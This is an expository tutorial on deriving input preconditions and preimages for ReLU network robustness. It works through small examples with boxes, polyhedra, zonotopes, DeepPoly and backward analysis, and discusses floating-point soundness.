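# Deriving input preconditions for neural-network robustness with sets of polyhedra, and why the sets grow too large

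## What does it mean to guarantee a network's output from a condition on its input?

Neural-network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves. A proof can cover a whole region of inputs, usually infinitely many, whereas testing covers only a finite sample. Most verifiers start with a region of inputs and check whether every input in it leads to an acceptable output. A verifier can also start with the set of acceptable outputs and compute which inputs lead to them. The result is a precondition, a condition on the input that implies something about the output.

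Verifiers check properties that someone can write down, for instance that a slight change of brightness leaves a photograph's label unchanged, or that a robot never steers towards an obstacle. These properties are narrower than overall correctness. Albarghouthi (2021) observes in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat in a picture, so there is no complete specification to prove.

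### A small ReLU classifier

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers without loops. Each neuron computes z, a weighted sum of the previous layer's values plus a constant, and then usually applies a simple non-linear function. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(z, 0). A ReLU is active and outputs z when z is at least 0, and is inactive and outputs 0 when z is negative. The activation pattern is the list of which ReLUs are active and which are inactive. For all inputs with the same pattern, the whole network reduces to a single linear formula.

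A classifier has one output for each class and picks the class whose output is largest. The following network has two inputs, two ReLUs and two outputs, so it is small enough to work through by hand. Its inputs x1 and x2 each lie between −1 and 1.

- Weighted sums: z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2
- ReLUs: h1 = max(z1, 0) and h2 = max(z2, 0)
- Outputs: y1 = h1 and y2 = 1 − h2

Class 1 wins when y1 is at least y2 (a tie counts for class 1). Substituting the formulas gives h1 ≥ 1 − h2, so class 1 wins exactly when h1 + h2 ≥ 1. For the input (0.8, 0.1), the sums are 0.9 and 0.7. Both are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. The outputs are y1 = 0.9 and y2 = 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, so class 1 wins. For (0.3, 0.8), the second sum is negative and its ReLU outputs zero, but the first is at least 1, so class 1 still wins.

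| Input (x1, x2) | z1, z2 | h1, h2 | y1, y2 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.1) | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.9, 0.3 | 1 |
| (0.3, 0.8) | 1.1, −0.5 | 1.1, 0 | 1.1, 1 | 1 |
| (0.2, 0.3) | 0.5, −0.1 | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 1 | 2 |

### Local robustness

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes the network give a wrong answer. The change can be physical as well as digital. In *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) show two physical changes that occur on real traffic signs, a patch of graffiti and a patch of sunlight.

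Local robustness is the absence of such perturbations around one particular input. Fix an input c to which the network assigns class y, and fix a distance ε. The network is locally robust at c if every input within ε of c also gets class y. Verifiers often measure distance in the maximum norm, written ‖·‖∞, which is the largest change to any single coordinate. For a greyscale image with brightness from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.2 lets every pixel become up to 0.2 lighter or darker, independently of the others. Albarghouthi writes the property as a triple:

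{ ‖x − c‖∞ ≤ ε }  r ← f(x)  { class(r) = y }

The left-hand condition is the precondition, the middle part runs the network f on x and stores the result in r, and the right-hand condition is the postcondition, or output property. The triple holds if every x that satisfies the precondition produces an r that satisfies the postcondition. A counterexample is an x that satisfies the precondition but produces an r that violates the postcondition. The notation resembles that of Hoare logic, a system from 1969 for proving programs correct.

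In the small network, let c = (0.8, 0.1) and ε = 0.2. Then x1 ranges from 0.6 to 1 and x2 from −0.1 to 0.3. The smallest possible z1 is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 and the smallest possible z2 is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, so both ReLUs are active over the whole square. Therefore h1 + h2 = z1 + z2 = 2·x1, which is at least 1.2, so the network always outputs class 1. At ε = 0.4 the property fails because the square includes the point (0.4, 0.1), where h1 + h2 is 0.8 and the network outputs class 2.

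A precondition can also set thresholds on the inputs instead of describing a neighbourhood of one input. In one of Albarghouthi's examples, a network steers an aircraft away from others by picking the action with the lowest score. If the other aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away and slow while the network's own aircraft is fast, the score for doing nothing must stay below 1,500. Someone with knowledge of aircraft had to choose those thresholds, and Albarghouthi is among those who think finding the right properties is harder than proving them.

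### Preconditions as the unknown

A failed robustness proof gives little information. Liu, Liu and Chen (2024), in *Synthesizing Boxes Preconditions for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that one counterexample is enough for a verifier to declare an entire region unsafe, even when large parts of it satisfy the property. The failure at ε = 0.4 above is such a case, since the smaller square inside it is entirely class 1. The alternative is to leave the precondition blank and solve for it:

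{ ? }  r ← f(x)  { y1 ≥ y2 }

The exact solution is the preimage of the output property, the set of all inputs that the network maps to an acceptable output. Because inputs normally have a limited range, *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines the preimage within a bounded input region. Its example is a network that takes a position on a two-by-two grid and assigns it to one of four parking lots. The preimage of "lot 1 has the largest score" is the part of the grid that the network labels as lot 1, and a person can compare it with the lot's true boundary.

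Verifiers describe such sets with linear inequalities. One linear inequality, such as y1 − y2 ≥ 0, defines a half-space, which consists of a flat boundary and everything on one side of it. A polyhedron is the set of points that satisfy finitely many linear inequalities, and a polytope is a bounded polyhedron. A box is a simple polytope that limits each coordinate to an interval. The maximum norm is convenient because the points within ε of c in that norm form a box. In Euclidean distance they form a ball, which finitely many linear inequalities can't describe exactly.

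Every polyhedron is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The set of outputs for which class 1 wins is a polyhedron, with one inequality for each rival class, but its preimage, the set of inputs that produce those outputs, often is not. The small network assigns class 1 to the inputs (0.3, 0.8) and (0.3, −0.8), but not to their midpoint, (0.3, 0), where h1 + h2 = 0.6 and class 2 wins. An exact description of the class-1 inputs therefore requires a union of several polyhedra.

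### Sufficient and necessary preconditions

Finding the whole preimage takes a lot of computation. In *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) say that provable methods scale poorly because the problem is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the ways to make a logical formula true. Most practical methods instead compute a set that is too small or too large, and the two errors have different consequences.

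An under-approximation is a subset of the preimage. It is a sufficient precondition because every input in it satisfies the output property, though inputs outside it may satisfy the property too. The square around (0.8, 0.1) with ε = 0.2 is a sufficient precondition for class 1, but it leaves out (0.3, 0.8), which is also in class 1. An over-approximation is a superset of the preimage. It is a necessary precondition because every input outside it violates the property, though inputs inside it may violate it too. For the small network, x1 ≥ 0 is a necessary precondition for class 1. If x1 is negative, then z1 + z2 = 2·x1 is negative, so at most one of z1 and z2 is positive. That one is below 1 because x2 adds at most 1 to x1, so h1 + h2 is also below 1. The condition is not sufficient, because the class-2 input (0.2, 0.3) satisfies it.

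Sufficient and necessary preconditions are easy to find if their size does not matter, since for any property the empty set is sufficient and the full input region is necessary. A useful method makes sufficient preconditions as large as it can, or necessary ones as small as it can. The largest sufficient precondition and the smallest necessary one are both equal to the preimage.

In ordinary programs, the largest sufficient precondition and the smallest necessary one can differ. *Inferring Sufficient Conditions with Backward Polyhedral Under-Approximations* (Miné, 2012) gives an example of a loop that starts with a number j between 0 and 10, adds a random amount between 0 and 1 a hundred times, and should end with j no greater than 105. Every starting value has some run that ends well, so a necessary precondition cannot exclude any of them. Only starting values up to 5 end well in every run,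 so the largest sufficient precondition stops at 5. A trained classifier of the kind above makes no random choices, so each input has one output and the two preconditions are the same. Any difference between the sufficient and necessary preconditions computed for a network therefore comes from the approximation.

Program analysts sometimes prefer necessary preconditions to sufficient ones. Cousot, Cousot and colleagues (2013), in *Automatic Inference of Necessary Preconditions*, built a tool that suggested conditions for calling a piece of code. In an early attempt the suggestions were sufficient but not necessary, and professional programmers reported them as bugs because they ruled out calls that would have worked. Cousot and colleagues concluded that a tool should reject only calls that are certain to fail. *Sufficient Incorrectness Logic* (2023) likewise treats necessary preconditions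 as over-approximations of the set of starting states that can reach a good result. For a network in a safety-critical system, sufficient preconditions are usually preferred. Liu and colleagues object to over-approximations because they admit inputs that violate the property, which a robustness guarantee must exclude. The disagreement is about whether a false rejection or a false acceptance is the worse mistake.

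### Soundness, completeness and abstract interpretation

An analysis is sound if its conclusions are never wrong, and complete if it also reaches a conclusion whenever there is one to reach. Cousot (2008), in *Abstract Interpretation*, describes how a sound but incomplete analyser raises false alarms, warning of possible violations where none exist. Soundness allows error in only one direction, which depends on the task. A verifier that computes the outputs of a given input region may over-approximate them but must not miss any. A method that looks for sufficient preconditions may only under-approximate, because it must never include a bad input. Some methods relax soundness. Marzari and colleagues use randomly built decision trees to propose regions, and give a statistical guarantee that holds with high confidence and allows a bounded error.

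Abstract interpretation is a general way to build sound analyses. Cousot and Cousot (1977), in *Abstract interpretation*, presented it as a single framework for static analysis, which examines programs without running them. A program usually has too many possible executions to examine one by one, so the analyser carries a description of a whole set of values through the program instead. These descriptions, such as boxes or polyhedra, and the operations on them form an abstract domain. For each step of the program, an abstract transformer turns the description before the step into a description after it, or the reverse when the analysis works backwards. If every transformer is sound, the whole chain is sound. A feed-forward network suits this method because it has no loops and its steps are only weighted sums and ReLUs. *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019) builds on AI², an earlier system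 that analysed networks in this way using boxes, polyhedra and zonotopes, which are polytopes symmetric about a centre. AI² could also keep a limited number of such shapes at once.

Boxes are the simplest abstract domain, but they produce a false alarm on the small network. For the square around (0.8, 0.1) with ε = 0.2, adding and subtracting the end points gives z1 between 0.5 and 1.3 and z2 between 0.3 and 1.1. All these values are positive, so h1 and h2 have the same ranges. The output y1 then lies between 0.5 and 1.3, and y2 between −0.1 and 0.7. These ranges overlap, so the analyser cannot rule out that class 2 wins somewhere in the square, although the direct calculation above proved that it never does. z1 reaches its minimum at x2 = −0.1 and z2 at x2 = 0.3, so no single input minimises both, but a box treats each number separately and loses this connection. With ε = 0.1, the ranges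 shrink to between 0.7 and 1.1 for y1 and between 0.1 and 0.5 for y2, and the proof succeeds. Polyhedra can express relations such as z1 + z2 = 2·x1, which is enough to prove the larger square too, but they require more computation.

### What preconditions are for

The most direct use is run-time monitoring. A monitor checks each input against a sufficient precondition before the network acts on it. If the input passes, the output property holds, so the output doesn't need to be checked. If it fails, the system can fall back on another component. Liu and colleagues propose this as a shield for networks that operate in open environments. Miné describes a similar use in ordinary software, where a program runs a fast version of a function without safety checks whenever a sufficient condition shows that the checks are unnecessary. A small precondition causes needless fallbacks. For example, a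 monitor that accepted only the square around (0.8, 0.1) would reject (0.3, 0.8), which the network also classifies as class 1.

Preconditions can also bound how often a property holds. Zhang and colleagues define a quantitative property as the claim that at least a proportion p of an input region, by volume, satisfies the output property. In their parking example, the claim might be that the network gives the right answer on at least 90% of lot 1. Local robustness is close to the special case p = 1. A sufficient precondition gives a lower bound on the proportion, and a necessary one gives an upper bound. For the small network, the input square has area 4, the sufficient precondition found above has area 0.16, and the necessary precondition x1 ≥ 0 has area 2. Class 1 therefore wins on at least 4% and at most 50% of the square, a wide range because both sets are crude approximations.

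However, the volume of a set of inputs may not reflect how often those inputs occur. Most combinations of pixels are noise, as Albarghouthi notes, and a network that behaves well on 95% of them might still fail on most actual photographs. Björklund and colleagues address this by letting the user supply a non-uniform distribution over the inputs. They use the method to assess fairness, by comparing a network's outcomes for different groups, and to detect inputs unlike those the network was trained on.

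Engineers can use the same measurements to choose between networks trained for one task. Liu and colleagues suggest comparing candidates before deployment to see which meets the specification of the larger system. A larger sufficient precondition may only mean that the analysis was tighter for that network, but the comparison is reliable when one network's lower bound is above the other's upper bound. Preimages are also used in training. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) builds an approximate search for unsafe regions into the training of networks that certify the safety of a control system.

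## How does an analyser compute with polyhedra, and why might it need several?

An analyser can carry a polyhedron through a network layer by layer, from the inputs to the outputs. Unlike a box, the polyhedron can keep linear relations between numbers along the way. Another square of inputs to the small network, where x1 and x2 each lie between −0.4 and 0.4, shows the difference. Class 2 wins wherever h1 + h2 is below 1, so the task is to prove that h1 + h2 is below 1 on the whole square.

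Boxes are too imprecise here. Both z1 and z2 lie between −0.8 and 0.8, so h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 0.8. The best upper bound that boxes give on their sum is therefore 1.6, but the true maximum is 0.8. Other abstract domains give tighter bounds and differ in how much computation they need.

### The polyhedral domain

Patrick Cousot and Nicolas Halbwachs introduced polyhedra as an abstract domain in 1978. Their analysis finds linear equalities and inequalities that hold among a program's variables on every run. Bagnara, Hill and Zaffanella write in *Applications of Polyhedral Computations to the Analysis and Verification* that the idea saw little development until the 1990s because nobody had published efficient, robust software for it.

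A polyhedron has two descriptions. The constraint description lists its inequalities. The generator description lists its vertices, and every point of a bounded polyhedron is a weighted average of those vertices. (An unbounded polyhedron also needs rays, the directions in which it continues forever.) The input square has four inequalities, −0.4 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.4 and −0.4 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.4, and four vertices, its corners. Bagnara, Hill and Zaffanella, in *The Parma Polyhedra Library*, describe software that works with both descriptions, because some operations are fast on one and some on the other. A network analysis needs four operations:

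| Operation | Purpose | Easy description |
|---|---|---|
| Affine image | apply a layer's weighted sums | vertices: map each one |
| Intersection | restrict the set to one case of a ReLU | constraints: combine the lists |
| Join | merge the cases again | vertices: combine the lists |
| Emptiness test | drop impossible cases, check the property | vertices: see whether there are any |

An analysis alternates between these operations, so it has to convert between the two descriptions, which can differ enormously in size. A box in n dimensions has 2n inequalities but 2ⁿ vertices. For a greyscale image of 784 pixels, that is 1,568 inequalities and about 10²³⁶ vertices. Other shapes have few vertices and exponentially many inequalities. An analyser can avoid some conversions, for instance by using linear programming to test emptiness directly from the inequalities, but the join is harder to compute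 without vertices.

The analyser computes the affine image exactly. In the small network, the first layer maps the corners of the input square to the (z1, z2) points (0.8, 0), (0, 0.8), (0, −0.8) and (−0.8, 0), so the image of the square is the diamond |z1| + |z2| ≤ 0.8. A box around the diamond would also contain (0.8, 0.8), which no input in the square produces, since z1 + z2 = 2·x1 can't exceed 0.8.

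Intersection is exact too, because two lists of inequalities together describe another polyhedron. The join is usually inexact. It gives the smallest polyhedron that contains both of its arguments, which for bounded polyhedra is their convex hull, and the hull of two separate polyhedra includes the space between them. The join never loses points, which a forward analysis requires for soundness.

Some sets have no smallest enclosing polyhedron. For example, any polygon that encloses a disc can be made smaller by cutting off a corner with another tangent line. A ReLU network never turns a polyhedron into a curved shape, so this problem arises only when the input region is curved, like the set of inputs within a given Euclidean distance of a point.

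### Carrying a polyhedron through a ReLU

A ReLU is not an affine map, but it is affine on each side of zero. In 2018 Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, in *AI2*, used this to analyse a layer one neuron at a time. For a polyhedron P and a neuron with weighted sum z, the steps are:

1. Intersect P with z ≥ 0 and leave the result unchanged, since the ReLU outputs z there.
2. Intersect P with z ≤ 0 and set z to 0 at every point, which flattens this piece.
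3. Discard a piece if it is empty, and join what remains.

(AI² uses z < 0 in the second step. Including zero changes nothing, because both cases output 0 there.)

The first ReLU splits the diamond along the line z1 = 0. The right half is a triangle with vertices (0, 0.8), (0, −0.8) and (0.8, 0). The ReLU flattens the left half onto the segment from (0, −0.8) to (0, 0.8), which is already an edge of that triangle, so the join is the triangle itself. The second ReLU splits this triangle along z2 = 0 and flattens the lower half onto the segment from (0, 0) to (0.8, 0). The join is the triangle with vertices (0, 0), (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.8), which consists of all points (h1, h2) with h1 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ 0 and h1 + h2 ≤ 0.8.

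To check the property, the analyser intersects this triangle with the violating half-space h1 + h2 ≥ 1 and tests whether the intersection is empty. Here it is empty, so the network predicts class 2 for every input in the square. A classifier with ten classes needs nine such tests, one for each other class.

A calculation by cases confirms that 0.8 is exact. Within each activation pattern, h1 + h2 is a linear formula:

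| z1 | z2 | h1 + h2 | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 | 2·x1 | 0.8 |
| ≥ 0 | ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 0.8 |
| ≤ 0 | ≥ 0 | x1 − x2 | 0.8 |
| ≤ 0 | ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single polyhedron was therefore enough for this proof, even though the analysis merged the cases after every ReLU.

### When the join loses too much

A linear inequality holds on a convex hull exactly when it holds on every piece used to form the hull. An analyser can therefore join the pieces just before checking such a property without losing precision. The robustness of a classifier is such a property. The points that the hull adds matter if another layer of ReLUs follows, or if the property contains an "or".

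The loss appears on a smaller set of inputs, the vertical line through the middle of the full input square, where x1 = 0 and x2 runs from −1 to 1. On this line z1 = x2 and z2 = −x2, so at most one of the two ReLUs has a positive output. The possible values of (h1, h2) form an L, made up of the segments from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and from (0, 0) to (0, 1). The convex hull of the L is a filled triangle that contains (0.5, 0.5), which no input on the line produces.

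Suppose another neuron computes g = h1 − max(h1 − h2, 0), which equals the smaller of h1 and h2. On the line, g is always 0. An analyser that has already joined the two segments must allow for every point of the triangle, so it can prove only that g is at most 0.5. No later operation can recover the lost precision, because the triangle doesn't record which of its points came from real inputs. An analyser that keeps the two segments separate finds g = 0 on each.

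The powerset polyhedral domain makes this possible. Its elements are finite sets of polyhedra, and each set represents the union of its members, called disjuncts. The operations carry over from single polyhedra:

- The affine image of a set consists of the affine images of its disjuncts.
- An intersection with a half-space applies to each disjunct separately, and the analyser drops any that become empty.
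- The join is simply the union of two sets, without a convex hull.
- The set satisfies the output property if every disjunct does.

The analyser also removes redundant disjuncts, meaning those that lie entirely inside another. For the square within 0.4 of (0, 0), the four activation patterns produce a triangle, two segments and a point in terms of h1 and h2. Both segments and the point lie inside the triangle, so the set shrinks from four disjuncts to one. On the vertical line, neither segment contains the other, so the analyser must keep both.

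Comparing disjuncts in pairs takes little computation but misses some redundancy, because a disjunct may lie inside the union of several others without lying inside any one of them.

With the powerset domain, every step is exact for a ReLU network, but the analysis can require many disjuncts. Each unstable ReLU, one whose input can be positive or negative, can split every disjunct in two, so k unstable ReLUs can produce up to 2ᵏ disjuncts. The number grows similarly in an analysis that runs backwards from an output property, which also has some additional sources of growth.

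### Zonotopes and bounded sets

Even single polyhedra were too slow for AI². Gehr and colleagues report that the polyhedral domain took several days on their smallest networks, the smallest of which had three layers of 20 neurons. Most of their experiments used zonotopes instead. A zonotope is the set of points

c + ε1·g1 + ε2·g2 + … + εm·gm, with every ε between −1 and 1,

where c is the centre and each g is a fixed vector. Starting from the centre, a point can move any distance up to the full length of each vector, forwards or backwards. The shape is therefore always symmetric about c. The input square is a zonotope with centre (0, 0) and vectors (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4).

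An analyser can compute the affine image of a zonotope exactly, without its vertices, by mapping only the centre and the vectors. Several neurons can share the same ε, which preserves some of the relations that a box loses. However, a ReLU's case split cuts a zonotope into parts that are usually not symmetric and hence not zonotopes, so the analyser has to add points. The join adds more. Gehr and colleagues compare the domains on the four points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). Their box around these points contains nine points with whole-number coordinates, their zonotope seven and their polyhedron five.

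AI² can recover some of the lost precision with a bounded powerset domain, which allows at most N disjuncts. When a set has more than N, the analyser replaces two disjuncts with their join, and repeats this until at most N remain. It chooses the pair whose bounding boxes have the closest centres, on the assumption that joining near neighbours adds the least empty space. This rule is a heuristic, but the analysis is sound whichever pair it joins.

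Gehr and colleagues tested these domains on networks with nine layers of 200 neurons. For each dataset, they checked 60 properties, combining ten images with six strengths of brightening. Every pixel above a threshold could become lighter independently of the others. For handwritten digits, boxes proved 11 of the 60 properties and single zonotopes proved 43. Sets of up to 64 zonotopes proved more at each of the four strengths where single zonotopes had left properties unproved. For colour photographs, boxes proved 25 and single zonotopes 35, and the larger sets proved more at four of the strengths but not at the greatest.

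A small example from *Optimization and Abstraction* shows how a second disjunct can complete a proof. The paper presents Charon, a verifier that learns from sample problems which abstract domain to use and how to split the input region. The example network has two inputs between 0 and 1, two ReLUs and two outputs:

- Weighted sums: z1 = x1 − 3·x2 + 1 and z2 = 3·x2 + 1
- Outputs: A = h1 + 1.1·h2 − 3 and B = −h1 + h2 + 1.2

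The property is that B always exceeds A, which is equivalent to 2·h1 + 0.1·h2 < 4.2. The second weighted sum is always positive, so only the first ReLU needs a case split. The active case leaves the values unchanged, and the inactive case sets h1 to 0, which produces a line segment. A single zonotope that covers both pieces also contains the point h1 = h2 = 2, where both outputs equal 1.2, so the proof fails. If each piece has its own zonotope, neither zonotope contains a violating point and the proof succeeds.

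One polyhedron would be enough to prove the property in this example. The convex hull of the two exact pieces has vertices (1, 1), (2, 1), (0, 4) and (0, 2), and the largest value of 2·h1 + 0.1·h2 at these vertices is 4.1. The single zonotope fails because it has to be symmetric, and the second zonotope makes up for that. The number of disjuncts an analysis needs therefore depends on both the network and the shapes the analysis uses.

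### One lower and one upper bound per neuron

*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduces DeepPoly, a system that uses a single polyhedron but restricts the form of its inequalities. Each neuron gets one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound in terms of earlier neurons, plus a plain interval. A network with n variables therefore needs at most 2n linear inequalities, whereas unrestricted polyhedra can need exponentially many.

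Weighted sums fit this form exactly. A ReLU also does if its input never changes sign over the region. For an unstable ReLU with input between l and u, where l is negative and u positive, DeepPoly uses the upper bound

h ≤ u·(z − l) / (u − l).

The upper bound is the straight line that joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the interval. Together with the two natural lower bounds, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, it encloses a triangle, which is the tightest convex shape for a single ReLU. DeepPoly keeps only the lower bound that leaves the smaller area. Keeping both would again lead to exponential growth, because a sum of p ReLUs with positive weights would have 2ᵖ lower bounds, one for each combination of the individual ReLUs' bounds.

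To turn these inequalities into numbers, DeepPoly uses backsubstitution. It starts with the formula for a neuron and replaces each variable by its bound in terms of earlier variables, until only inputs remain. Positive coefficients take the upper bound and negative ones the lower bound if the goal is an upper bound on the result. In the small network, with both inputs between −0.4 and 0.4, l is −0.8 and u is 0.8 for each ReLU. The calculation runs as follows:

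1. The ReLU bounds are h1 ≤ 0.5·z1 + 0.4 and h2 ≤ 0.5·z2 + 0.4.
2. Adding them gives h1 + h2 ≤ 0.5·(z1 + z2) + 0.8.
3. Substituting z1 + z2 = 2·x1 gives h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 0.8.
4. Since x1 is at most 0.4, the sum is at most 1.2.

The bound of 1.2 is tighter than the 1.6 from boxes, but it is still too loose to prove that the sum stays below 1. Singh and colleagues use a network with the same first layer as an example. For inputs between −1 and 1, they get a bound of 4 with boxes and 3 with backsubstitution, and scaling these by 0.4 gives 1.6 and 1.2.

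The remaining error comes from treating each ReLU separately. At the input (0.4, 0), both weighted sums are 0.4, so both ReLUs output 0.4. The straight-line upper bound allows each output to reach 0.6 independently of the other. The convex hull in the earlier calculation avoided this error because it covered both ReLUs together. Splitting the cases also removes the error, because each ReLU is linear within a case.

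Backsubstitution moves backwards through the layers to compute a number that bounds a neuron's value over a given input region. The analyser fixes this region in advance and uses it in step 1 to find l and u, and again in step 4. Backsubstitution therefore does not compute a precondition, because in a precondition computation the input region is the unknown.

The restriction allows DeepPoly to handle much larger networks than general polyhedra can. Singh and colleagues applied it to networks with up to 88,500 hidden neurons. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2021) adapted it to graphics processors in a verifier called GPUPoly, which proved robustness for a 34-layer network with about a million neurons in roughly 34.5 milliseconds. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues,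 2025) describes DeepPoly as still one of the most widely used verifiers based on abstract interpretation.

### Soundness with floating-point numbers

The calculations so far assume exact real numbers. Computers normally use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so they round the result of each operation. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out that a sound verifier must account for rounding both in its own calculations and in the network's execution.

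Verifiers handle rounding errors in their own calculations with a standard method called directed rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up so that the computed interval always contains the exact one. DeepPoly does this and also replaces each coefficient in its inequalities with a small interval. For general polyhedra, the Parma Polyhedra Library uses integers of any length instead of floating-point coefficients. Bagnara and colleagues explain that a single rounding error in the wrong direction can invalidate the whole result, and that handling such errors efficiently for polyhedra was an open problem.

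Exact arithmetic in the verifier does not solve the second problem, because the network itself still rounds. For example, suppose the small network's input is x1 = 0.5 and x2 = −2⁻²⁵ (about −3 × 10⁻⁸). In exact arithmetic, h1 = 0.5 − 2⁻²⁵ and h2 = 0.5 + 2⁻²⁵. They add up to exactly 1, so the two outputs tie and class 1 wins. Single precision, the common 32-bit format, represents h1 exactly but rounds h2 to 0.5. Then y1 is 0.5 − 2⁻²⁵ and y2 is 0.5, so class 2 wins. An exact preimage of class 1 therefore includes this input, even though the network returns class 2 when it runs in single precision.

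Errors this small matter only near a decision boundary. The proof for the square around (0, 0) is safe, since 0.8 is far below 1. Murray looked for larger effects in a verifier that computes in exact arithmetic and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. The verifier bounds how quickly the outputs can change, and certifies an input if this bound guarantees that the winning class keeps its lead everywhere within distance ε. For three ordinarily trained image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only at distances between roughly 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search among ordinary images at the usual distances found no counterexamples.

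A network's designer can make the errors much larger. Murray took the digit classifier, added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer, and subtracted the effect again in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, the two changes almost entirely cancel. In single precision, the large numbers leave too few digits for the smaller signal. The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the verifier certified 9,549 out of 10,000. For 24 of the certified images, Murray found another image within the certified distance that the network classified differently.

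The order of operations also matters. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0 if evaluated from left to right, because the first addition rounds away the 1. In double precision the answer is 1, and subtracting before adding gives 1 in either format. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that a correct bound on the exact output can miss the output of the deployed network. Interval bounds do cover it if they follow the deployed network's precision, rounding rules and order of operations. If the order is unknown or changes between runs, as it can on parallel hardware, interval bounds computed in one order may miss a possible result. Szász and colleagues know of no verifier that is sound in that situation, but Müller and colleagues say that GPUPoly's intervals capture every possible order and rounding mode.

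Allowing for rounding can also make an analysis much less precise. GPUPoly lost most of its certificates on most of the networks when Murray tested it in single precision, because its allowance for rounding error was so large. Murray's method bounds the network's rounding error separately and lost few certificates on all but one of the networks, but it covers a different kind of analysis from the polyhedral one.

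Many verifiers still make no such allowance. In July 2026, Tsao and Talbot's *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* reported a preliminary test on nine problems with known answers. With the separate counterexample searches that verifiers often run first switched off, the leading verifier αβ-CROWN and the GPU version of another verifier, PyRAT, each classified two unsafe networks as safe, errors that Tsao and Talbot attribute to rounding. PyRAT's sound version, which runs only on CPUs, made no mistakes but solved just one of the nine problems within five minutes. Tsao and Talbot's own sound solver also made no mistakes and solved two.

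Another option is to verify the program code that runs the network, with the floating-point operations written out. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares eight general-purpose program verifiers on 912 tasks of this kind. Without additional models of library functions, ESBMC gave no wrong answers but reached a conclusion on only 162 tasks. CBMC answered 371 correctly but reported 121 nonexistent violations. PeSCo declared ten faulty programs correct, which is a more dangerous mistake.

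## How is a precondition computed backwards from an output property?

A backward analysis starts from the set of acceptable outputs and works back to the inputs one step at a time. At each step, a backward transformer finds all the values before the step that lead into a given set after it. For weighted sums and ReLUs, finite sets of polyhedra can represent the result exactly.

### Undoing a weighted sum

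A layer's weighted sums have the form y = Wx + b, where the matrix W holds the weights and the vector b holds the constants. Suppose the acceptable values of y form a polyhedron {y : Cy ≤ d}, with one inequality in each row of C and d. Replacing y by its formula gives C(Wx + b) ≤ d, so the preimage is

{x : CWx ≤ d − Cb}.

The analyser multiplies matrices but never inverts one, so the formula also works for a layer that maps many inputs to the same output. *The inverse problem for neural networks* (Forets and Schilling, 2023) gives the example y = −0.46·x1 + 0.32·x2 + 2 with y between 2 and 3. The matrix has one row and two columns, so it has no inverse. Substituting for y gives 0 ≤ −0.46·x1 + 0.32·x2 ≤ 1, an infinite band in the plane of inputs.

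Each inequality on y becomes one inequality on x, so this step adds no inequalities. Some of the new inequalities may be redundant, and if they contradict each other, the preimage is empty. Substitution needs only the inequalities, so this step avoids the slow conversion between vertices and inequalities.

In the small network, the property "class 1 wins" is y1 ≥ y2, or −y1 + y2 ≤ 0 in the standard form. Substituting y1 = h1 and y2 = 1 − h2 gives −h1 − h2 ≤ −1, which is equivalent to h1 + h2 ≥ 1.

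### Undoing a layer of ReLUs

A ReLU with input z and output h needs two cases, and each case turns a polyhedron of outputs into a polyhedron of inputs:

- **Active:** h = z, so the analyser writes z in place of h and adds the inequality z ≥ 0.
- **Inactive:** h = 0, so the analyser writes 0 in place of h and adds the inequality z ≤ 0.

For a whole layer, the analyser makes this choice for every neuron. Let s be an activation pattern, and let D be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. The preimage of {h : Ch ≤ d} is the union, over all patterns s, of the polyhedra

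{z : CDz ≤ d, with zi ≥ 0 for each active neuron i and zi ≤ 0 for each inactive one}.

Multiplying by D removes the inactive neurons from the original inequalities. The only remaining constraint on an inactive neuron is that its input is at most 0. That input has no lower bound, so the preimage of a single point can be unbounded. For two ReLUs, the preimage of the output (0, 0) is the entire quadrant where both inputs are at most 0.

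Forets and Schilling continue their example by treating the infinite band as a set of ReLU outputs:

- With both ReLUs active, the preimage is the part of the band where both coordinates are positive.
- With only the second active, the condition becomes 0 ≤ 0.32·z2 ≤ 1, so z2 lies between 0 and 3.125 and z1 can be any number up to 0.
- With only the first active, the condition would require −0.46·z1 ≥ 0, which no positive z1 satisfies.
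- With both inactive, the output is (0, 0). This point lies in the band, so the whole quadrant of non-positive inputs belongs to the preimage.

When all neurons are inactive, it is enough to check that the zero vector satisfies the inequalities. Earlier work instead found the outputs that an activation pattern can produce, intersected them with the target set, and then undid the ReLUs. For n inactive neurons, this takes at least n + 1 inequalities to describe the single point 0, although n are enough to describe the region of inputs. Forets and Schilling reorder the calculation to avoid the extra inequalities.

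### The algorithm for a whole network

A complete backward analysis repeats these two operations:

1. Start with the polyhedron, or the set of polyhedra, that describes the acceptable outputs.
2. Take the layers in reverse order. If a layer has ReLUs, replace each polyhedron by its pieces, one for each activation pattern, and discard the empty ones.
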